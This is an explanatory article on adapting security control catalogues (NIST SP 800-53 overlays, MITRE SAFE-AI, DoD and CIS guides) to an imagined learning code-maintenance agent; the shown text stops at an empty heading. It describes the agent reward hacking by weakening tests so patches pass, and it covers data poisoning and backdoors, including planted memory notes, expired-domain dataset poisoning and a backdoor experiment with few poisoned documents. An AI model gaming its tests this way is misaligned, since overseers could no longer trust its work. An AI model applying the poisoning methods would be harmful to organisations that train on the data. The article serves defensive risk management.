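# Information assurance controls for AI agents that learn

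## What information assurance controls are, and what makes an agent that learns different

Information assurance is the practice of managing risk to information and the systems that hold it. An information assurance control is a safeguard that an organisation chooses in order to reduce a stated risk, such as a password rule, a locked server room, or a log of who changed which file. Governments and companies have kept catalogues of these controls for decades, written mostly for ordinary software, which does not change until somebody installs an update.

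Organisations now also run AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as editing files or sending messages. Some are learning agents, whose behaviour changes with experience. A learning agent that a company tests and approves in March can behave differently by April, even though no developer has changed its code. The old controls still apply to it, but it is harder to know that they still work.

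An imaginary company uses an agent to maintain its billing software. The agent takes a bug report, reads the code, writes a patch, runs the automated tests and submits the patch to a human maintainer, who accepts or rejects it. It has a memory, where it keeps notes on things like which tests tend to fail for unrelated reasons. It can also save scripts it has written and run them again later. Every weekend, the company fine-tunes the underlying language model (trains it a little further) on the patches that maintainers accepted that week, so the agent that starts work on Monday is slightly different.

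### The five aims

Information assurance has five aims under the standard US definition, which appears in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *information assurance (IA)*. Each aim has a plain meaning for the maintenance agent.

- Confidentiality means that only people and programs with permission can read the information. The agent breaches it by pasting a customer's record into a public bug report.
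- Integrity means that nobody alters information without authority. An outsider who slips a false note into the agent's memory breaches it.
- Availability means that authorised users can get at the information and the system when they need them.
- Authentication means establishing that a user, a message or a program is what it claims to be. A bug report that appears to come from the head of engineering may not.
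- Non-repudiation means keeping evidence good enough that whoever did something cannot later deny it.

The last aim is harder to meet when the agent itself changes. A log entry showing that "the agent" made a change does little to explain it unless the entry also records which version of the model was running and which notes were in its context.

The aims also conflict. Keeping copies of the model on several servers improves availability but gives a thief more places to steal it from.

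### From defence "IA controls" to the NIST catalogue

For about a decade, "IA control" was a formal term in the US military. In 2003 the Department of Defense issued Instruction 8500.2, which set the controls for its information systems. *An Analysis of Department of Defense Instruction 8500.2 'Information Assurance (IA) Implementation'* (Campbell, 2012), written for Sandia National Laboratories, counted 157 controls in eight subject areas. One required NIST-certified encryption for sensitive data crossing a commercial or wireless network. The controls a system needed depended on two ratings: how much integrity and availability it required (three grades), and how secret its contents were (classified, sensitive or public). These ratings combined into nine levels, with about 76 controls at the least demanding and 115 at the most demanding. Many controls differed only in strength. Merging those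 left 109, of which 43 applied unchanged at every level.

Campbell thought the layout's one decisive advantage was that a user could print the instruction, keep the pages for the system's level and throw away the rest. It was a lookup scheme, and neither rating depended on how the system behaved once it was running.

In March 2014 the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity* (2014) cancelled that instruction and replaced the term "information assurance" with "cybersecurity". In the same week the department replaced its own accreditation process with NIST's, which put defence and civilian agencies on the same standards for the first time, according to InformationWeek's *Defense Department Adopts NIST Security Standards* (2014). A Navy notice, *DoD Instructions Lead to Change in Cybersecurity Term* (2014), explained that the new term was adopted because it covers more. But the definition in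 Health.mil's *Cybersecurity* (2015), a glossary page of the military health service, has the same five aims and mainly lengthens the list of things to protect, adding several kinds of communications system. "Cybersecurity" is now the more common word, but older documents about "IA controls" and newer ones about "security controls" deal with largely the same safeguards.

Most of those safeguards now have an entry in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually called SP 800-53. US federal agencies must use it, and anyone else may. It sorts controls by topic into 20 families, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for access control, CM for configuration management and SR for supply chain risk. Each family contains base controls, many of which have enhancements that add to or strengthen them. An organisation cannot adopt an enhancement without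 its base control.

Many controls also have blanks for the organisation to fill in. AU-4, for instance, requires enough storage to keep audit records for a period the organisation chooses. Its one enhancement, AU-4(1), requires moving the records to a different system at an interval the organisation also chooses. The maintenance agent's owner might write in "one year" and "every ten minutes". An assessor judges the control against the completed sentence, so a careless value produces a weak control that passes its assessment.

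The blanks also matter because much of the agent's protection will come from what NIST calls common controls, which one part of an organisation runs and many systems inherit, such as the login service, the network boundary and the central log. NIST warns that an inheriting system cannot assume a control fits its risks just because the identifier matches. If the company's security team reviews access logs once a week, that may suit forty human programmers but is less suitable for an agent that submits hundreds of patches between reviews.

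Few of the catalogue's controls are written for a particular technology, so each organisation has to work out how they apply to its own systems. In August 2025 NIST requested comments on a plan to do some of that work for AI through control overlays, which are sets of controls selected from the catalogue and adapted to one kind of system.

### What a control does, and how anyone knows that it works

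Practitioners commonly sort controls by when they act. A preventive control stops the event, a detective control reveals it, and a corrective control limits or repairs the damage. The definition in NIST's glossary uses nearly the same division: "protection, detection, and reaction". For the maintenance agent, a preventive control would be an account that cannot publish code without a maintainer's approval. A detective control would be an alert whenever a patch edits the tests, and a corrective one would be restoring last week's model and an earlier copy of the memory. Correction is the least certain to succeed for a learning agent, because anything harmful it has learned since then may remain in places that nobody thought to restore.

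NIST distinguishes between the functionality of controls and their assurance. Functionality is the features, mechanisms and procedures in place. Assurance is the measure of confidence that these are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". Some controls in the catalogue exist only to provide assurance, by generating evidence about how the system behaves.

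*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) uses a more detailed version from earlier work by Barnard and Von Solms. It has one test for functionality and three for assurance. Suppose the company installs a scanner that checks each note before the agent stores it.

- Functionality: the scanner exists and is switched on.
- Assurance of correctness: it runs without errors on every note, including notes that one of the agent's own scripts writes.
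- Assurance of effectiveness: it achieves what the policy wanted, which is to keep planted instructions out of memory.
- Assurance of operation: the staff follow the procedure, and do not release everything in the quarantine folder on a Friday afternoon.

A company can satisfy the first two with an inspection, but machine learning complicates the third. To gain assurance, NIST advises making the system easier to analyse through disciplined architecture, specifications, code style and configuration management. That works when the system can be checked against a specification. Breier and colleagues point out that training data defines a machine-learning model, whereas a specification defines an ordinary program. The model's outputs can vary, and its inputs are so large, and related to its outputs in such complicated ways, that exhaustive testing is hard or impossible. The probability of a correct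 answer may be very high but never reaches 1, and an attacker may aim only to lower it slightly without anyone noticing.

They were writing about models in general, before agents with memories were common. Their argument is if anything stronger for the maintenance agent, since even the evidence the company manages to gather describes the model as it was last week. The functions in the catalogue, such as access rules, carry over to such an agent fairly well. Assurance carries over badly where a control relies on the agent's own behaviour, and much better where the control operates outside the agent.

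### From categorising a system to monitoring it

Choosing controls is one stage of a longer process. The seven steps in NIST's *About the Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) would go like this for the maintenance agent:

1. Prepare. The company settles who answers for security risk and how much of it is tolerable.
2. Categorise. It analyses how bad the impact would be if the agent leaked, corrupted or lost the information it handles.
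3. Select. It picks controls from SP 800-53 on the strength of a risk assessment.
4. Implement. It puts the controls in place and documents how.
5. Assess. It checks that they are present, operate as intended and produce the desired results.
6. Authorise. A senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk and let the agent operate.
7. Monitor. The company keeps watching both the controls and the risks.

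An authorisation rests on evidence about a system in a particular state. Security staff call the recorded, approved state a baseline configuration, and they judge later changes against it. An official who authorises the maintenance agent on a Thursday has seen evidence about its model and memory as they were that day, and both will have changed by Monday. Unless the official signs again every week or the authorisation covers a range of changes specified in advance, it applies to a version of the agent that no longer exists.

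People also complain about outdated approvals for systems that don't use AI. In September 2025 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, announced a replacement for its version of the framework, describing the old version as "overly reliant on static checklists and manual processes". The department promises that the new scheme, which has five phases (design, build, test, onboard, operations), will replace "snapshot in time" assessments with automated, continuous monitoring. That criticism comes from a press release promoting the replacement, and NIST's framework already had continuous monitoring as its last step, so some of the fault presumably lay in how people used it. NIST's framework remains in use, and NIST finished revising its guide to writing security plans under it in June 2026. But if periodic assessment was too slow for ordinary defence systems, it is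 also too slow for a system that retrains every weekend.

The idea of a system that alters itself is not new to security policy either. In 2014 the Department of Defense asked that components, where possible, "reconfigure, optimize, self-defend, and recover with little or no human intervention", and leave an audit trail when they try to. A conventional component of that sort switches between settings that engineers have written, whereas the maintenance agent learns new behaviour that nobody has written.

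### How the agent changes

Weight updates are the most thorough kind of change. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine its output. Training on a few hundred accepted patches can alter how the agent handles tasks unlike any of those patches. No one can read the difference between two sets of weights the way a programmer reads the difference between two versions of a file. But the company runs the training process, knows when the change happens, and can restore the old weights.

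An agent that keeps a memory is a learning agent even if its weights never change. Memory can also change its behavior faster than training can, because a note the agent writes can affect its work minutes later, with no release process. It helps that people can read the notes, but a note that looks harmless on its own may be harmful in the task where the agent retrieves it.

New skills and tools extend what the agent can do. A saved script is ordinary code, so ordinary code review works on it. The risk is that abilities accumulate and can be combined. A script that reads the customer database and a later one that posts to a public web page may each be reasonable, but together they create an unapproved route for leaking data.

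These changes affect one another. Suppose the agent stores a mistaken note that a certain security check is obsolete, and then writes patches that leave the check out. A busy maintainer accepts a dozen of them, and at the weekend they become training data. Deleting the note on Monday doesn't change the agent's habit of leaving out the check, which is now in the weights. An ordinary program doesn't acquire habits this way, and a corrective control that covers only the agent's memory won't remove them.

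### What there is to protect, and from what

For an ordinary program, the company would protect the code, data and accounts. The maintenance agent adds several assets to protect, because anything it learns from can change what it does.

| Asset | In the maintenance agent | If protection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The patches accepted each week | A bad example affects later versions |
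| Memory | Notes and saved scripts | A false note steers the next task |
| Reward signal | Test results and maintainers' verdicts | Training strengthens the wrong behaviour |
| Weights | The model file that goes live on Monday | A thief copies the agent, or a saboteur alters it |
| Permissions | Rights to read code, run tests and submit patches | Every other fault does more damage |
| Logs | Records of actions, notes and versions | Nobody can work out what happened or undo it |

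The reward signal is the asset most easily overlooked. It is whatever measure of success determines which behaviour training reinforces. In the example, it is a maintainer clicking "accept", which hardly looks like an asset.

Outside attackers can harm these assets or use them to do harm. Most of the security literature on machine learning concerns attackers, and the survey of attacks by Breier and colleagues covers several of the rows above: poisoning of training data, theft of a model through repeated queries, recovery of confidential training records from a model's answers, and tampering with the file where the model is stored. Of these, only data poisoning, which is planting training data or memories meant to change a model's behaviour, exploits learning directly. An attacker might poison the maintenance agent just by submitting a bug report worded so that the agent saves part of it as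 a note.

Honest mistakes can cause harm without an attacker. The agent might misread a report and delete an important setting, or a maintainer might accept a faulty patch that the agent then trains on.

The agent may also come to pursue something its operator did not intend. The simplest form of this is reward hacking, where the agent scores well on the measured objective without doing what was intended. The maintenance agent gets credit when tests pass and a maintainer accepts the patch, and it can make a test pass by weakening it. If maintainers accept a few such patches, the weekend's training makes the agent more likely to produce others. This can happen without malice, and whether or not the agent "wants" anything, because training selects for the behavior that earned credit.

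The source of the harm affects which controls help. Authentication keeps strangers out but is useless against an agent that already holds a valid account. NIST describes federal information security programmes as protecting against "unauthorized activity or system behavior", yet an agent can game its tests without taking any step that its permissions forbid. Human review works tolerably well against honest mistakes because they do not adapt to the reviewer. But when an agent is trained on accepted work, the faults that reviewers miss go into the training set along with the good patches, so over many weeks the agent can drift towards those kinds of fault. Because the maintainer's approval is also part of the reward signal, it becomes less effective as a control.

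### Putting a number on risk

The usual way to compare such different troubles is to multiply the probability of each event by its impact and add up the results:

risk = sum over all events of (probability × impact)

Here is a year of the maintenance agent, with invented figures and one event for each source of harm.

| Event | Probability in a year | Impact (dollars) | Product (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
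| A planted note leads the agent to leak a password | 0.02 | 3,000,000 | 60,000 |
| A mistaken patch takes the billing service down | 0.50 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| The agent weakens tests, and hidden defects reach customers | 0.10 | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Total | | | 150,000 |

Suppose having a second reviewer for every patch that touches a test would halve the last probability, to 0.05, and cost 10,000 dollars a year. The expected loss would fall by 25,000 dollars, so the control would pay for itself. The remaining 125,000 dollars is the residual risk, the risk that the authorising official accepts once controls are in place. Calculating the effect of several controls against the same event takes more care, because they may fail together.

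The total of 125,000 dollars doesn't show how much losses will vary from year to year. In most years the company will lose much less, but in a rare year it will lose more than 3 million, which might put it out of business. The probabilities are also guesses, and there is little history to base them on for a new kind of system.

With a learning agent, the probabilities are also guesses about a particular version. Suppose a few months of retraining make the agent more prone to edit tests, and the last probability triples from 0.05 to 0.15 even with the second reviewer in place. That event now contributes 75,000 dollars and the total is 175,000, more than before the company added the control. The second reviewer is still working and every item on the checklist is still ticked, but the figure the official signed is 125,000.

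## How general control catalogues have been adapted to machine learning

In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (October 2023) pointed out that SP 800-53 listed about 1,000 detailed controls for cybersecurity and that AI had no equivalent. They wanted NIST or an industry body to write a catalogue for the most capable models. Later work in the United States has mostly adapted existing catalogues instead. NIST, the research organisation MITRE, the Department of Defense and the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS) have each taken a general catalogue and worked out which parts matter for AI. Their starting points differ, so companies that follow different organisations will end up with different lists of controls.

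### How NIST makes an overlay

NIST decided to build its overlays on existing frameworks after workshop feedback, according to its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. NIST does not require anyone to use the overlays.

The most detailed account of the method is an outline that NIST (2026) issued in January for discussion at another workshop. It works like this:

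1. Assume a baseline. SP 800-53B, a companion to the catalogue, lists the controls that suit systems of low, moderate and high impact. NIST assumes that the organisation has rated its AI system as moderate and already has the moderate list in place.
2. Map the attacks. NIST goes through NIST AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and matches the attacks and their known mitigations to controls in SP 800-53.
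3. Check the matches against the baseline. Some of the matched controls are on the moderate list, so the organisation should have them already. The overlay adds the others.
4. Tailor each control. NIST states whether the control applies during training, deployment, maintenance or continuously, and what the organisation has presumably done already. It can then change the wording of the requirement, suggest values for the blanks, or add to the explanatory discussion.

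SC-07(10), the entry on preventing exfiltration, is an example of this method. An attacker can extract some of a model's training data with well-chosen queries, and can extract more if they know more beforehand. SC-07(10) is not on the moderate list, so the overlay adds it. NIST applies it to deployment and maintenance, reasoning that ordinary IT methods may be enough to stop leaks during training. In the new discussion, NIST suggests testing whether an outsider can feed the model data that helps extract more of its training data, and testing more often when that data is sensitive.

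The outline works through eleven controls in this way and names 48 more as candidates. Five of the eleven are already on the moderate list. NIST did not change the wording of any of the eleven requirements. It added discussion to each and, for the one on vulnerability scanning, also suggested values for a blank.

The overlay may include a control enhancement without its base control, because NIST assumes that the organisation already runs the base control on the underlying IT system. A start-up that adopted only the overlay could therefore have enhancements without the base controls they build on. NIST has asked reviewers for other ways to decide which controls an organisation already has, and intends to revisit the assumption.

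### What NIST has planned and what has appeared

The project covers five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and AI developers. NIST plans to publish the overlays as a series of reports, with both agent cases in one volume.

| Planned report | Subject |
|---|---|
| NISTIR 8605 | Overview and method |
| NISTIR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
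| NISTIR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| NISTIR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers |
| NISTIR 8605D | Using AI agents, single and multiple |

The maintenance agent would need 8605D and, because it runs on a fine-tuned language model, probably 8605B as well. NIST expects organisations to combine volumes, but the January outline has content only for 8605 and 8605A.

NIST's outline for predictive AI uses two scenarios, and in both the model continues to learn, as the maintenance agent does. One model uses sensor data to predict which machines will fail, and its owner updates it based on which repairs proved necessary. The other screens job applicants, and its owner updates it after interviews and hires. The hiring model learns from its users' judgments, much as the maintenance agent learns from maintainers who click "accept".

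The timetable has slipped. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the target for the first two reports to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026, with the whole series due to be final in 2027 if resources allow. In early December 2026, the project's home page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed no public draft. The latest news there was that the project had changed its name on 20 October 2026 from COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) to COSIS, because an executive order required federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST did not alter its earlier documents, so both names will remain in use for some time.

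A voluntary overlay may still become hard to avoid. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 directs the Pentagon to create a security assessment framework for the AI it buys. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the Pentagon will probably look to NIST's guidance when it writes the framework (*NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*).

### One control worked through: least privilege

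Least privilege means giving a user or program only the permissions its task needs. The catalogue lists it as AC-06 (older documents write AC-6). It is on the moderate list, so the company in the running example already applies it to its staff. NIST marks it as continuous and notes that an organisation may control access to the AI system with the same login and permission system it uses for everything else.

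The tailoring extends the control to non-human identities, the accounts that programs use. NIST wants "users, services, models, and pipelines" to have the minimum set of rights. It suggests giving each training pipeline, each service that runs a model, and each monitoring agent its own identity, and restricting each account to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. It also expects permissions to change over the life of the system.

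Suppose the company has been running all its automated programs under a single account. To apply the tailored control, it first lists the programs that act on the system, then gives each one its own identity and records what that identity needs.

| Identity | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| The agent at work | Read the billing code, run tests, write notes, submit patches | Write to the training set or the model files |
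| The weekend training job | Read the week's accepted patches and the current weights, write a new model file to a holding area | Touch the billing code, the memory or the live model |
| The release job | Copy an approved model file to the live service | Change the file |
| The monitor | Read logs and outputs, send alerts | Write anything else |

The company then sets the training job's permissions to lapse on Monday morning, because the job needs them only at the weekend. Finally, somebody tests the result by logging in as the agent and trying to save a file in the training folder.

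That test matters because, when the agent and the training job shared an account, a planted bug report could have led the agent to write a poisoned example straight into the training folder without a maintainer's involvement. The log would have recorded only that the shared account wrote a file. With separate identities, the attempt fails and the log records that it came from the agent rather than the training job.

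Least privilege reduces the impact of an event more than its probability. In the invented risk table, the leaked password has an impact of 3 million dollars and an expected yearly loss of 60,000 dollars. If the only password the agent can read opens a test server, the impact might be 200,000 dollars, which lowers the expected yearly loss to 4,000 dollars even though the agent is just as easy to fool. This reduction remains after retraining because it depends on the agent's permissions, not on what the agent has learned.

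Two difficulties remain. The agent's saved scripts run under the agent's own identity, so a script it wrote in March can use any permission it has gained by July. The agent also has to be able to edit tests, because some bug fixes require it, so any set of permissions that lets it do its job also lets it weaken a test. If a maintainer accepts a patch that does this, the patch enters the training set as an example by the approved route.

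### How MITRE, the defence department and CIS choose controls

Ee and colleagues described three ways to organise safeguards: by the functions an organisation must perform, by the stages of a system's life, and by the methods attackers use. The later guides each roughly follow one of these approaches, though some combine them.

MITRE's *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) starts with threats from ATLAS, the organization's knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. It assesses how each threat would affect four elements of a system (its environment, AI platform, models and data) and assigns controls to each combination of threat and element. Against the loss of a model, for example, the environment needs access enforcement, least privilege and the removal of unneeded functions. The report selects 100 controls from SP 800-53. Of these, 78 are already on the moderate-impact list,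 7 are only on the high-impact list, and 15, including the control on provenance, are on no list.

The most useful addition in SAFE-AI is a column listing the risks that remain after controls are applied. For model poisoning, Kressel and colleagues warn that attacks may go undetected despite vigilant monitoring and testing. They also supply interview questions for assessors and a rule that suits learning agents well. If a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must assume that the model now contains that information. So if an accepted patch contains a customer's record, the company should protect the weights trained on that patch as carefully as the record itself.

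SAFE-AI has a row for "excessive agency", where an AI component has more permissions, functions or autonomy than it needs. It recommends least privilege, separation of duties, least functionality and human approval for all actions. Approving every action would make the maintenance agent close to useless, since it opens hundreds of files a day. A more basic problem is that SAFE-AI adds to three steps of NIST's process (prepare, select and assess) and treats the others as "largely unaffected", including authorisation and monitoring, which are the hardest steps for an agent that retrains every weekend.

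The defence department's tailoring guide (DoD, 2025) lists controls separately for design, development, deployment and monitoring. Each list has one column for the infrastructure and another for the model, so a team can see which safeguards the model can inherit from the machines that host it and which it needs for itself. The model goes through a security assessment but does not need its own authorisation. The evidence from that assessment goes into the infrastructure's file, and an official authorises the infrastructure and model together.

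The guide covers least privilege in more detail than NIST's outline. It includes AC-06(08), which stops software from running with more privilege than whoever started it and so helps somewhat with saved scripts. But AC-06(08) and configuration change control are on the development list and not the deployment list. The maintenance agent is in both phases at once, so its owner would have to merge the two lists. DoD does recognise that AI systems may change continually while in use.

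The guide also lists "Continue Training After Deployment" among 23 threats to deployed systems, and notes that how attackers can get at a model depends partly on when the organisation stops its learning. All 23 threats share a single paragraph of mitigations, so readers cannot tell which mitigations apply to continued training. The development list alone fills eight pages, and teams must decide which entries are appropriate and feasible.

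CIS works from its own catalogue, the CIS Critical Security Controls. With the security companies Astrix and Cequence, it produced separate guides for language models, for agents, and for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI systems to tools and data. CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) covers the layer where an agent plans and uses tools. According to CIS's *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior*, the guide calls for a list of permitted tools, access checks on every tool call, a full trace of actions, and human approval for high-impact actions. Requiring approval only for these actions is much less burdensome than requiring it for everything. For the maintenance agent, they might include changes to tests and to the payment code.

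CIS adds controls for an agent's memory. SAFE-AI defines AI data as the data people use to train and tune models, which leaves out the notes an agent writes for itself. CIS treats memory as a highly sensitive asset because it shapes what the agent decides. It calls for access control, rules for retention and deletion, and validation of a note before the agent uses it. It also distinguishes agents that run on a provider's service from those an enterprise runs itself, because whoever runs the agent controls its memory and logs. In July 2026, CIS followed the guides with a spreadsheet for tracking which safeguards an organisation has put in place across models, agents and connections (CIS, 2026).

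The CIS guide fits the maintenance agent best as a starting point. SAFE-AI is better for explaining the remaining risk to an authorising official, and the defence guide is better for dividing the work between the people who run the servers and the people who train the model.

### Which sources of harm the controls address

The table sorts the eleven controls that NIST worked through by the three sources of harm: outside attackers, honest mistakes, and an agent with unintended aims, represented here by reward hacking. "Stated" marks a purpose that appears in NIST's tailored text or the attack codes attached to it. The other entries are judgements about what the control would do in practice, and a few are debatable.

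| Control | Attackers | Mistakes | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-06, least privilege | Stated | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| CM-02, baseline configuration | Stated | Helps to undo them | Little |
| CM-04, impact analyses | Stated | Stated | Only if analysts look for it |
| RA-05, vulnerability scanning | Stated | Little | None |
| SA-11(02), threat modelling | Stated | Little | None |
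| SA-15(01), quality metrics | Stated | Stated | Only if a metric captures it |
| SA-15(08), reuse of threat information | Stated | Little | None |
| SC-05(03), denial-of-service monitoring | Stated | Stated | None |
| SC-07(10), preventing exfiltration | Stated | Limits the damage | Little |
| SI-03(08), detecting unauthorised commands | Stated | None | None |
| SI-04(02), real-time monitoring | Stated | Some | Only if it looks unusual |

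All eleven entries address attackers, and three also mention faults that can occur without one. The entry on impact analyses covers small configuration changes that can cause bias or drift, the one on quality metrics covers reliability, and the one on denial of service includes a model whose own runaway updates make it unavailable. None of the eleven mentions a model that scores well without doing what its owner wanted.

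The 48 other candidates do little to change this. Many, such as penetration testing and checks that components are genuine, are aimed at intruders. Separate test environments and fail-safe procedures help with mistakes. Eight concern the handling of personal data. Event logging, log review and traceability could help someone discover reward hacking afterwards, but no control on the list addresses whether the measure of success is a good one.

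When the maintenance agent weakens a test, it uses a permission it is supposed to have. A vulnerability scanner finds no known flaw in the model, and no unauthorised command appears in the input. If the company measures quality by the share of tests that pass, its score improves.

Most of this follows from NIST's method, which finds controls by working through a taxonomy of attacks. Harms with no attacker are covered only where one of those controls happens to address them too. Ee and colleagues had listed an exclusive focus on adversaries as the main limitation of threat-based approaches. SAFE-AI has the same bias, though Kressel and colleagues note that accidental threats can have similar consequences and deserve attention. The excessive agency row is a partial exception, because overly broad permissions are dangerous whoever or whatever misuses them.

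NIST may address reward hacking in its agent volume. The outline for predictive models is incomplete by its own description, and those models have no tests to edit. The assumed moderate baseline also helps because it includes separation of duties (AC-05), which the company could apply by requiring a second reviewer for patches that touch tests. But the baseline doesn't specify that edits to tests are where the company needs that reviewer.

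### Whether tailoring is enough

The argument for using existing catalogues is partly practical, since many organisations already run SP 800-53 controls and have people who know how to assess them. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* maintains that the catalogue can manage risk to AI with methods similar to those for any other software. AI systems also run on ordinary servers, so an attacker who breaks into the server can steal the model. CIS likewise presents its guides as a way to secure AI "without introducing a new framework". More than three quarters of the controls in SAFE-AI are ones that a moderate-impact system should have anyway, which supports this view.

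A shared catalogue also lets a company compare this month's assessment of a learning agent with last month's, as long as it keeps the same list of controls while the agent changes. A special framework for each new kind of AI would make such comparisons harder and would probably be out of date by the time anyone finished it; NIST's overlays are already late.

In tailoring SP 800-53 for AI, NIST has so far put nearly all of its advice into the discussion sections and left the wording of the requirements unchanged. An assessor who checks AC-06 against its requirement could pass a company that has never considered its training job's account. NIST seems aware that the catalogue may have gaps, because the outline invites reviewers to propose controls that SP 800-53 does not contain.

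Some of the missing controls also differ in kind from those in SP 800-53, which cover matters such as who may change a file and whether a component is genuine. Addressing reward hacking requires a check on what training reinforces. A new control might require the owner of a learning agent to test the reward signal against known ways of cheating before each round of training, and to stop the training if any of them scores well. An organisation could include this test under the existing control on quality metrics, but few would think of it from reading that control.

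*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), covers incidents in which an agent compromises its operator's policies or safeguards by taking significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. The policies can be implicit, such as the shared understanding that the maintenance agent should not weaken tests, even though its permissions allow it to edit them. The ten practices are voluntary and mainly intended for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

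Yet NIST, NSA and CISA built the practices on existing guidance and refer throughout to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for organising security work. NIST is taking a similar approach with its incident response guidelines. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's report on a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, lists updating those guidelines among future work, along with possible new resources for model developers. The report covers malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks.

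On this evidence, a separate catalogue for AI looks unnecessary. Tailoring existing controls works well against attackers, because most of what protects a model from them also protects any other valuable file or service, and it works tolerably against mistakes. The existing controls can also limit the damage from reward hacking and keep a record of it, but they don't address its cause. A few new controls on reward signals and on what enters the training set would probably help the maintenance agent more than further discussion of the existing ones.

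## Protecting what the agent learns from: training data, memory and reward

The maintenance agent learns largely from material that other people write. Suppose a stranger files a bug report about how the billing software reads invoices, and in it recommends a small open-source library that would fix the problem. The stranger owns the library and plans to add harmful code to it later.

The agent may save a note that this library is the right tool for invoices, and it may also write a patch that uses it. If a maintainer accepts the patch, the weekend's training can make the agent slightly more likely to use the library, even without the note.

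### One bug report, from arrival to habit

The company can place a control at each of these points. Several of the controls below come from guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published with US, British and New Zealand agencies.

1. Source approval. The company decides in advance which sources the agent may learn from. A public bug tracker is a poor one, so the company might let the agent read the report but keep anything based on it out of memory and training until somebody has vouched for it.
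2. Hashing. When the report arrives, the system computes its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters even one character.
3. Provenance record. A signed ledger, which people can add to but not edit, records where the report came from. Later entries link it to the note and the patch.
4. Content screening. A filter or a second model checks the report, the note and the patch for planted instructions and suspicious code.
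5. Quarantine. The note and the patch wait in a holding area that neither the agent nor the training job can read, until somebody has dealt with whatever the screening flagged.
6. Signature. The maintainer who accepts the patch signs it with a private key. The agencies recommend signatures for fine-tuning data and for the human feedback used in training, and they want whoever revises a dataset to sign the revision.
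7. Check before training. The training job verifies the database before it starts. If the check fails, the agencies advise aborting the run and auditing the whole database.
8. Rollback. The company keeps old versions to return to. OWASP's *General controls*, from a non-profit that works on software security, recommends tracking versions of code, configuration, training data and models in combination.

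Hashes are especially useful for data that stays on other people's servers. Some large public datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address can replace what it points to. The agencies estimate that an attacker could often buy enough addresses to poison such a dataset for about $1,000, and in some cases for $60. If the list's compilers recorded a hash of each file, a replacement file's hash won't match and the downloader can discard the file.

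### What a signature proves

A valid signature on the accepted patch proves that somebody holding the maintainer's key signed exactly those bytes. If only the maintainer has the key, the company knows who approved the patch and that nobody has altered it since. The signature is not evidence that the library is safe, that the maintainer read the patch carefully, or that training on it will teach the agent anything good.

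Hashes and signatures can detect changes made to training data after it is hashed or signed, but not poisoning that was already there. Wikipedia, for example, publishes snapshots of its pages at known times, so an attacker can make an edit just before a snapshot and get it into the published copy before a volunteer reverts it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites an analysis in which attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

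Google's *Controls*, a list of safeguards for AI, includes five aimed specifically at data poisoning, besides general ones such as attack exercises. Four of the five concern custody: keeping an inventory, limiting access, protecting integrity and using secure tools. Only "training data sanitization" involves examining the data's contents. Spotting a harmful example that arrives by the approved route therefore depends almost entirely on content screening, and recent experiments give little reason to rely on it.

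### How few poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some fixed share of a model's training data, which would make large models harder to poison. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and some runs with different amounts of clean data.

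The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger. In this case, the model would produce gibberish after a particular phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

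The behaviour was narrow, and 13 billion parameters is now small for a language model. In its summary of the work, Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors in code. It adds that attackers are limited mainly by whether they can get their documents into the training set. To do that with the maintenance agent, an attacker would have to get a patch past a maintainer.

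Souly and colleagues also ran fine-tuning experiments, which are closer to what the company does each weekend. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. Further training on clean data slowly weakened this backdoor, but the rate depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. A few months of good patches might therefore gradually remove a backdoor, but the company couldn't count on it.

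If the company limits patches based on public reports to 1% of the training set, it allows 50 of them in a set of 5,000 but 500 in a set of 50,000. The limit therefore gets weaker as the company collects more data. A limit on the number from each source would be better, although an attacker can exceed it by opening several accounts.

### Poisoned data that passes inspection

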